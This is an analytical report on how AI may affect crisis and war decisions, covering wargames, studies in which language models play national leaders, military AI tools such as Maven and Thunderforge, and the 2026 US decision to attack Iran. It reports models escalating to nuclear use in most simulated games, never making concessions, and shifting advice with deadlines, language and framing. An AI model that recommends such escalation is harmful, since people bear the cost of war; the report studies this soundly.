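Crisis games include a rival who responds and colleagues who argue. Experiments that ask one person to accept or reject one piece of advice have neither. Players act as a government, read a briefing, choose a response and then learn what the other side has done. In some recent games, language models make the choices instead of people. Researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one feature of it, but a game can't show what leaders would do in a real crisis.

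### Experienced players and a rival with AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre, ran something close to a controlled trial in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, an invented state whose small ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a rival called Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear forces that could survive an attack. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that Purple had some AI.

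The organisers had scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds, whatever Green did. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third round, it hit Green's own airfields, ports and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

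Knowing about Purple's AI had no observable effect on players' strategy in the first round. Players with and without this knowledge combined several kinds of pressure, with about the same average force, and later gave similar ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the third round, however, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a heavier conventional attack, which some defended as "escalating to de-escalate". CSIS concludes that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun.

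Real governments resemble the second group, because they have no reliable way to measure a rival's military AI. The escalation finding would therefore matter a great deal if it were secure, but a game with 29 players is too small to establish it. With about 15 players in each group, a game can reliably detect an effect only if it makes the average player in one group more aggressive than about five-sixths of the other. A smaller effect on strategy could easily have gone unnoticed. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS describes six main comparisons, and if knowledge of AI had no effect on any of them, at least one of six independent tests would still look significant about a quarter of the time.

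The games also provide little evidence about the decision to start using force, because every player had to recommend a military response in the second round. The players had no AI of their own, so the games tested the effect of fearing a rival's speed but not the effect of faster staff work.

The players' discussions are more informative about that fear, because both groups tried to slow the crisis down. Those who knew little about Purple's AI wanted more contact with its leaders and were willing to slow their own operations to allow time for diplomacy. Those who knew more considered attacking the part of Purple's network that supported its leaders' decisions, so that people could respond before machines did. Trying to gain time this way would be dangerous, since Purple could see it as the start of a larger attack. Players also realised that Purple's software might misinterpret extra surveillance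 flights, but sent them anyway. Phua describes the same pattern in real stand-offs.

CSIS gives a reason not to worry too much about the flights, which is that wars are rare, so software that learned from past cases would usually classify increased surveillance as routine. That is plausible, but the same tendency would make the software slow to recognise a real attack, just as past Soviet conduct misled American analysts before the Cuban missile crisis.

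### An imaginary adviser in a Taiwan crisis

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research centre, in which experts on technology and on the region worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how it worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and the experts did not trust it automatically.

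Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude from this scenario that AI could slow decisions down. AI systems sort information but also produce more of it, which someone has to check. Leaders would also have to consider whether the rival was using AI and how it was shaping the rival's moves. In one part of the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was false, while an angry public and Congress demanded a tougher response. Public anger can hurry leaders as well as confuse them, so the video might instead speed up a decision. Anyone can also make a fake video, whether or not governments use decision-support software.

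The workshop had no comparison group and nobody timed the discussion, so it gives a reason to expect delay but no estimate of its length. The delay might also shrink with use, because experts who first see a system during a crisis will ask how it works, while a national security council that had trained with it would already have asked. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend such training, partly so that officials can use the tools quickly when time is short.

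They also describe how an AI adviser could cut a discussion short. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior analysts might hesitate to contradict a system everyone believed to be brilliant. The agency that built the system could also gain influence. In the United States that would probably be the Department of Defense, which has the most money, and its software might favour different actions from a system built by diplomats. A cabinet could then reach agreement sooner because it mistook one department's view for neutral analysis.

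### The Hoover Institution's games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run a much larger game on AI in a crisis between the United States and China. She said in an interview published by Hoover that about 300 people had played it over two or three years. The game introduces a new AI-enabled weapon, asks players how they would use it, and then has something go wrong with it. Her preliminary finding is that people don't trust the AI and hedge when they adopt it. Her team also had language models play, and they mostly chose to keep some human control. Hardly anyone wanted people to work without machines, but players accepted a less effective weapon in return for human oversight.

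The game concerns weapons more than advice, and a model that recommends human control in it may only be repeating a common view from what people have written about AI. Schneider, Max Lamparth and others got less reassuring results in an earlier study, from 2024, in which language models and national security experts played the same kind of US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario changed the models' choices. Those models are now old, but few researchers have compared models directly with experts since.

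### Language models as national leaders

Games in which models play every side began to attract attention in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, had five models run invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that the researchers found no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. The results shaped the debate, but companies have long since replaced the models tested.

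Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its rival's move. It also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else.

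At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated it to all-out war. After a nuclear move, the rival reduced its own level of escalation only about a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them.

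Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40. On Payne's scale, 125 is a nuclear signal such as an alert, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Average escalation without a deadline | Average escalation with a deadline | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
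| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Near the end of a contest over resources, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and did not anticipate the escalation. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters approve of, made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate but did not rule it out, though he can't confirm this from outside the company.

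The deadline games also used different scenarios, including a feared first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, while the open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

The deadlines also differed from the time pressure that worries critics of AI, because they left the models just as much opportunity to think. Each turn, the models went through the same steps of assessment, prediction and choice, whether or not the game was about to end. The deadline made the position at the final turn permanent. A leader faces something similar when a rival's advantage is about to become irreversible, as many German leaders believed Russia's was in 1914. Payne's result therefore bears on how a model might advise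 a government that thinks it will soon lose its chance, but it gives no information about a government whose staff finish their work early.

The practical lesson for buyers is to test such software both with and without deadlines. A ministry that tried GPT-5.2 only in an exercise without time pressure would have seen cautious advice, but might have received more warlike advice in a crisis with a deadline, when officials had the least time to question it.

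### Whether the models or the rules escalate

The models never made a concession, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules of his game partly explain this. In each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose ground, and the game had no benefit to offset the loss, such as a grateful ally or a surviving population. Human players might also have escalated under these rules, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

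In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, give a reason to take the rules seriously. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They expected escalation because of the work by Rivera's group and Payne, but the two countries avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

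League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say this can't settle the matter. Their game also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, and they don't know whether this or the lack of a set goal made the first two versions calmer than Payne's. In the third version, players were told to win and used nuclear weapons even though they could still write their own moves. An order to win therefore seems to be enough to lead to nuclear use, even if it isn't the only cause. League and Dawson want a few hundred runs of one scenario on one fixed model, varying the goal and the format separately.

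*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) suggests that the choice of model also affects whether a simulated crisis leads to a nuclear launch. Touchent told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to win, against an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear launch always guaranteed victory under the rules, but in one version the country was already certain to win without it. Asked in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs, and four other models launched every time. All nine had the same goal and rules, so these differences came from the models.

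Rian Touchent, a researcher at Sorbonne University, mainly studied how language affected the models' decisions. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet's launches in the same version fell from 40 per cent to none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 53 to 13. The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Few cabinets would think to check whether the language of a memo affected its case for war.

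Other parts of a prompt also affect how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland, and all of them escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion. The study counted economic pressure, harsh speeches and leaving an alliance as escalation, along with military moves, so the result is only loosely connected to decisions to use force.

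How often a model uses nuclear weapons can vary widely with the test. GPT-5.2 launched them in all 90 of Touchent's English runs but used them in about one in six of Payne's open-ended games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and each chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers.

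Payne's figure of 95 per cent is higher than this one partly because it counts whole games rather than single choices. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, which makes 32 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. A low rate per decision can therefore produce a high rate per crisis if officials consult a system many times over several days.

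### What pushes a model towards war

Payne's games show how a crisis develops but make it hard to tell which fact led to which choice. In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin of Oxford University approached this problem with a survey method. He wrote five scenarios that resemble recent or feared conflicts, such as the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine and a war over Taiwan. He varied seven facts in each, which gave 128 versions per scenario and 640 in all. He asked GPT-4o mini 100 times per version whether it would order the operation within a month, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely).

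| Fact in the briefing | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| High public support at home | +26 |
| High chance of quick victory | +23 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1 |
| Many civilian deaths | −6 |
| Severe economic damage | −7 |
| Heavy losses among its own troops | −8 |
| Universal condemnation abroad | −9 |

The average score was 35, so the model leaned against war unless conditions favoured it. Public support and a good chance of victory together added about 48 points, while all four costs at their worst removed only about 29. Officials who favour a war are most likely to exaggerate public support and the chance of victory, and Renic noted that leaders have often overestimated their chances. A model given these officials' estimates would turn them into a recommendation, which a minister might mistake for independent support.

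The closing window, the nearest this experiment comes to time pressure, barely changed GPT-4o mini's score. But when Chupilkin ran the scenario that resembles Ukraine on four more models, the window raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 19 points. As in Payne's games, one model responded strongly to a deadline and others barely did. Average scores in the Ukraine-like scenario ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government's choice of supplier could matter more than any single fact in the briefing. All five models predate the current generation, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

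The models' advice also depends on which country they are advising. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put more than 66,000 questions to seven models, using 400 scenarios written by international relations specialists, with different countries swapped in. When the only choice was between force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The nuclear benchmark a year later tested newer models and found a different pattern. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine countries.

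Neither pattern is necessarily a bias. Jensen and colleagues point out that some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use, and they found models citing China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that matches its advice to a country's past policy will tend to recommend more of that policy, so it would be unlikely to make a government reconsider when its usual approach was leading it into war.

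In the 2025 benchmark's scenarios about intervening abroad, every model chose the strongest intervention less often when the researchers added a moderate option. Officials can therefore influence the answer without recommending anything, by giving a model a list of two options or by letting a model prepare that list for their minister.

### From choosing to advising

A language model that plays a leader makes the final decision, but a real leader can reject a model's advice. Leaders also know things that a game leaves out, such as what an ally said on the phone that morning and what a defeat would do to people they know. In the West Point experiment, cadets seldom adopted wrong advice when they could check it themselves. So a model that uses nuclear weapons in nearly every game may have little effect on a president who would never consider using them.

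Senior officials have ignored the results of simulations before. In 1964 the US government ran two political-military games about the war in Vietnam, known as the Sigma games. The players included Maxwell Taylor, McGeorge Bundy and John McCone, who had all advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. The games indicated that gradual escalation would be slow, costly and ineffective. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the players later recommended the same policies anyway. People who have made up their minds may give no more weight to a machine's forecast.

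Multiple-choice tests also record less than an adviser would write. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options left out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. Robert Kennedy's message to the Soviet ambassador on 27 October 1962 similarly combined a demand, a deadline and a concession, which a test allowing one letter per answer could not have recorded.

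These tests are more useful as evidence of which option a system would list first. A planning staff, human or artificial, will usually include a forceful option, as Taylor did on the first morning of the missile crisis. The order matters because leaders tend to fix on what they see first. In the nuclear benchmark, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave a nuclear threat as its single best answer in 22 per cent of responses. In those cases, a minister who asked it for one recommendation would have started the discussion with a nuclear threat. Payne (2026) makes a similar case in *Shall we play a game?*, a summary of his study for general readers. He writes that models are beginning to support human strategists, who need to know how the models reason, even though nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes.

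The options a system leaves off its list may matter more. The missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy gave up American missiles in Turkey, and Payne's models never chose concessions. If a planning tool ranked options the same way, it would put a concession last or omit it, and leaders would need extra time to think of it themselves, or would not think of it. Payne's scoring rules may have caused the pattern, so it is a reason to test planning tools, not a finding about them. Researchers could give the same models the briefings from October 1962, with names and dates disguised, and see where a trade of missiles appeared in their lists. The disguise would have to be good. League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, so the model was probably repeating history.

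A single answer can also mislead because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see one confident paragraph with no hint of this inconsistency. If the official asked five times and told the minister that the answers disagreed, the minister would have a reason to keep discussing. A model's inconsistency may therefore shorten or lengthen a debate depending on whether the people debating are told about it.

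Asking one model the same question repeatedly has limits, because every run shares whatever bias the model has. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak many times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Asking several models would help more, unless they were all trained on much the same text.

### How the games handled time

None of these studies recorded how long anyone deliberated.

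| Study | Who decided | How time came into it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 experienced players | Three rounds, the same for both groups |
| Chivvis and Kavanagh | Invited experts | They discussed speed but did not measure it |
| Hoover Institution | About 300 players, and language models | Schneider noticed when players stalled |
| Payne | Three models | A limit of 12 to 20 turns in 12 of the 21 games |
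| League and Dawson | AI players | Several turns |
| Chupilkin | Five models | One line of the briefing, on whether an opportunity was closing |
| Jensen and colleagues in 2025 and in 2026 | Seven models, then eight | None, since each question stood alone |

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or roughly 1,200 for each side in each turn. A leader would take about five minutes to read 1,200 words. That hardly matters in a crisis that lasts days, but in a missile alarm it would use up half or more of the time a president has. Somebody would have to shorten the text, and would therefore choose what the president saw.

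The best evidence from people is Schneider's observation that American players in her games, whether undergraduates or senior officials, nearly always begin by gathering intelligence, perhaps trying something covert, and "hedg[ing] for time". She calls this the throat-clearing move. League and Dawson say that wargames push players towards action more than real life does, so players who stall in a game might stall even longer in a real crisis. If leaders behave like this, having options ready early would not by itself make them act early. However, Schneider has seen some foreign groups open more aggressively, and she can't say why Americans wait.

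The Sigma games suggest how a game could directly test the effect of AI on deliberation. In those games a working group of officers and civilian officials met every day for two weeks and sent recommendations to a cabinet of senior players, who met less often. This separates staff time from deliberation time, as a real government does. Organisers could give some working groups AI planning software and let others work by hand, keep the rival's timetable the same, and record when options reached the cabinet and when the cabinet gave an order. In further games the rival would also have the software and would be ready sooner. Recruiting enough teams is possible, since Schneider's earlier series on cyber attacks and nuclear command drew 580 players in about 115 teams, though it took three years. Persuading real cabinet members to give up two weeks would be harder now than in 1964.

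## Military AI in use, and what is known of recent decisions for war

Nobody timed the players in those games, but real governments leave some record of when leaders met and when their forces moved. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran with the help of AI tools that tens of thousands of its personnel use, and journalists have reconstructed the meetings that led to the attack. Their accounts make it possible to compare how fast the software worked with how long the president took to decide.

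### How Maven turns data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were spending up to 16 hours a day watching drone video. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project's main product is a software platform called the Maven Smart System, or Maven for short.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform that collects satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user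 picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to copy this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who founded the project, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that made the gathering instant would speed up the work about 33 times, even if the analysis took as long as before. A staff assessing a rival's intentions probably spends a larger share of its time on analysis and argument, so the same software would speed up its work less.

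Maven also includes large language models. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Sean Batir, a former technical head of the project, told her that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Of Maven's functions, this is the closest to advice on whether to fight.

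Anthropic's Claude has supplied these functions so far. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on Claude's use. In simulated crises, different models gave very different advice about using force, so an officer who asks Maven the same question after a change of supplier may get a different answer.

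The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed the people involved and watched one of the exercises. She reports that the 20-person cell matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She omits details of the operational system, so outsiders can't check what "performance" covers. In an exercise, a failed check also doesn't lead to deaths as it could in war.

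Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to hit or reject. If a cell of 20 shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. These decisions would all come after a government had chosen to fight.

### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent claim

Thunderforge, a project to help headquarters plan whole campaigns, is closer to option generation. It combines language models with simulations and wargames. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the main contract to Scale AI, which is working with Anduril and Microsoft. The first users were to be the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that they would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region and make strategic assessments. According to ExecutiveGov's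 *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*, the project's lead, Bryce Goodman, wanted decision-makers to "operate at the pace required for emerging conflicts". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to try it in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise that summer.

The widely repeated claim that Thunderforge makes planning 36 per cent faster comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising the company's e-book. The page promises results from the two commands but omits which task staff performed, how many took part and what they were compared with. No independent test of the figure appears to be public, so it is best treated as a sales claim.

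Even if the figure is right, its importance depends on the kind of planning. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) puts the time needed for a regional war plan at up to two years, and cutting a two-year plan by 36 per cent would still leave more than 15 months. In the 96-hour crisis described earlier, cutting 48 hours of staff work by 36 per cent would save about 17 hours, giving leaders about 41 hours to deliberate instead of 24, provided the rival did not speed up.

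Scale AI expects the main near-term benefit to be better wargaming. Simulating a plan now takes specialists days or weeks, so staffs often skip it in a crisis. Software that runs simulations on request could let them test plans they would otherwise send to leaders untested, which would improve the advice even if it arrived no sooner. The company also concedes that such systems may produce "recommendations that compress deliberation".

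The armed forces have tested other software on similar work. In an experiment described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the best of several AI tools drafted tactical options faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. Air Force training doesn't usually cover the scenario used, which may have put the people at a disadvantage, and choosing the best of several tools makes the software look better. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a human staff with an AI-assisted one on mission analysis, the stage where planners work out what an order requires. The AI saved effort and wrote good text, but still needed people to supervise it. Neither experiment tested decisions about whether to go to war.

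AI may also shorten the time it takes to carry out an order. American staffs plan each day's air sorties over a 72-hour cycle, about as long as McNamara thought it would take to prepare a strike on Cuba in 1962. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests that AI would let the armed forces reconsider that decades-old timetable.

Better evidence on these systems may be slow to appear. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon now requires its offices to adopt the leading commercial models within 30 days of release, but has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. It also missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

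### Allied and Chinese programmes

American allies use some of the same software. NATO has adopted Maven, and alliance members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. According to DVIDS's *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Advances Readiness Through Strategic Industry Collaboration*, an official US military account, American and allied planners met in Tokyo to try tools that simulate a campaign faster than real time. Ukraine has its own systems, including Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and recommend actions. *What is Human in Judgment?* also describes Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters.

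Scale AI argues that NATO needs faster staff work because Russia could seize a small piece of territory in the first 72 hours and dare the alliance to take it back. The company sells a product meant to solve this problem, but the problem is plausible. If the 72 hours are fixed, faster staff work would give NATO governments more of that time to deliberate. It would help less if governments were slow because they disagreed about whether to fight.

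Less is public about China. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by a Harvard study group, reports that in 2020 China made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, part of its plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This university project doesn't show that Chinese commanders plan with such tools, let alone that China's leaders consult them.

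China also appears to be preparing to deceive an opponent's software. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, cites open-source accounts of exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew away the opposing side's strikes, and that side lost about half its forces. If governments come to expect such deception before a war as well, a careful staff would need longer to check any warning based on images.

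### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate targets and rank them by priority. Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office and was making the case for its work, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He also said that coordinating targets across the region had gone from weeks to hours, so the saving depends heavily on which part of the process is counted.

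Comparisons with earlier wars also differ. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. These comparisons are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing.

The first day was also unusual. Over the next 37 days, American forces hit an average of about 324 targets a day, a third of the first day's total. Commanders usually open a campaign with targets that their staffs have already studied, and in this case the staffs had weeks to study them. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, briefed the president on the sequence of attacks two days before the war began. Some of the first day's speed therefore probably came from weeks of preparation.

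One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir told journalists there was no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

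The deaths are established, but AI's role in them is not. Outdated intelligence could mislead staff whether or not they used AI, and Assaad and Williams had warned that fast processing does not make old data current. Investigators would need to find out when the school was added to the target list and who last checked it. The pace of the first day would matter less if staff approved the target before the war than if someone had seconds to approve it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

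### How Trump decided to attack

The decision to go to war took much longer than any of this targeting. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), an early New York Times account, describes weeks of secret discussions between the United States and Israel about an offensive. It reports that the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, had asked President Trump in December to approve an Israeli attack on Iran's missile sites. In mid-January Trump publicly threatened Iran over its treatment of protesters. According to Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran*, Netanyahu asked him on 14 January to delay any strike until Israel had stronger missile defences, and Trump agreed. American aircraft carriers and bombers began moving to the region later that month, and indirect talks with Iran started in early February.

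The fullest account of the last weeks is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a later New York Times reconstruction. On 11 February Netanyahu spoke to Trump and a few advisers in the White House Situation Room for about an hour, and the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service joined by video. Netanyahu argued that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks and bring down its government. He also said waiting would be riskier than attacking, because Iran would build more missiles and protect its nuclear programme better. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

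American intelligence analysts assessed the proposal overnight. The next day they told Trump's advisers that American forces could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbours. The analysts considered the other two parts, a popular uprising and a new secular government, detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the plans for regime change "farcical". Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and stayed interested in the first two aims.

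Over the next two weeks Caine warned that a long campaign would drain American stocks of weapons, especially interceptors, and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Trump expected Iran to give in before that happened. Vice President JD Vance openly opposed the war. Trump's two negotiators reported that they could probably reach some kind of agreement with Iran, but that it would take months.

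In late February, American and Israeli officials learned that Khamenei and other leaders would soon meet above ground in daylight. They thought the chance might not come again, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move fast. The last meeting began at about 5 p.m. on 26 February and lasted an hour and a half. Trump asked each person for a view. Vance called the war a bad idea but promised his support, and nobody else argued against it. Caine told Trump he had until 4 p.m. the next day to decide, and Trump sent the order 22 minutes before the deadline.

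Sixteen days passed between Netanyahu's presentation and the order, and about six weeks between Trump's public threats and the attack. Several advisers said the president had effectively made up his mind weeks before the end of that period and was undecided only about the date. If so, much of the apparent deliberation was time spent waiting for ships, aircraft and negotiators. By contrast, Kennedy changed his mind during six days of deliberation in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

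How the advisers used their time probably mattered more than how much they had. The reconstruction of 2026 describes nothing like the rival papers that Kennedy's advisers wrote and criticised. The group was very small, to prevent leaks. It left out the director of national intelligence, as well as the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with any loss of oil supplies.

The reconstruction does not mention AI. It relies on anonymous interviews, and by the time it was published in April, some of those involved had reason to present themselves as doubters. Those involved may also not have known which software analysts had used to prepare a briefing. Stanley says that Maven serves users up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president, but he was describing its support for the war, and he does not say when either of them began looking at it. AI may therefore have contributed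 to the overnight assessment or to the options Caine presented, but no public evidence shows that it did.

If AI did help, it could have saved very little time. Even if the overnight assessment took 12 hours and software had cut that to nothing, the saving would have been about 3 per cent of the 16 days. The president had a clear assessment within a day, and the warnings he set aside were available for the rest of that time.

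### Other recent decisions

In several other recent cases, a state struck after a fairly clear trigger.

| State that struck | Trigger | First strike | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, against targets in Pakistani-held Kashmir | Attack on an army base at Uri, 18 September 2016 | 29 September 2016 | 11 |
| United States, Britain and France, against Syria | Chemical attack in Douma, 7 April 2018 | 14 April 2018 | 7 |
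| India, against Pakistan | Bombing of a police convoy at Pulwama, 14 February 2019 | 26 February 2019 | 12 |
| Pakistan, against Iran | Iranian strike in Pakistan, 16 January 2024 | 18 January 2024 | 2 |
| Iran, against Israel | Strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus, 1 April 2024 | 13 April 2024 | 12 |
| India, against Pakistan | Killing of tourists at Pahalgam, 22 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | 15 |
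| United States, against Iran | Israel's attack on Iran, 13 June 2025 | 22 June 2025 | 9 |

These intervals do not measure how long leaders deliberated. A week after the Pahalgam killings, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi told his armed forces they could choose the method, targets and timing of the response. The political decision therefore probably took about half of the 15 days, and military preparation may have filled the rest. In June 2025 the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join Israel's attack, and American bombers struck two days later.

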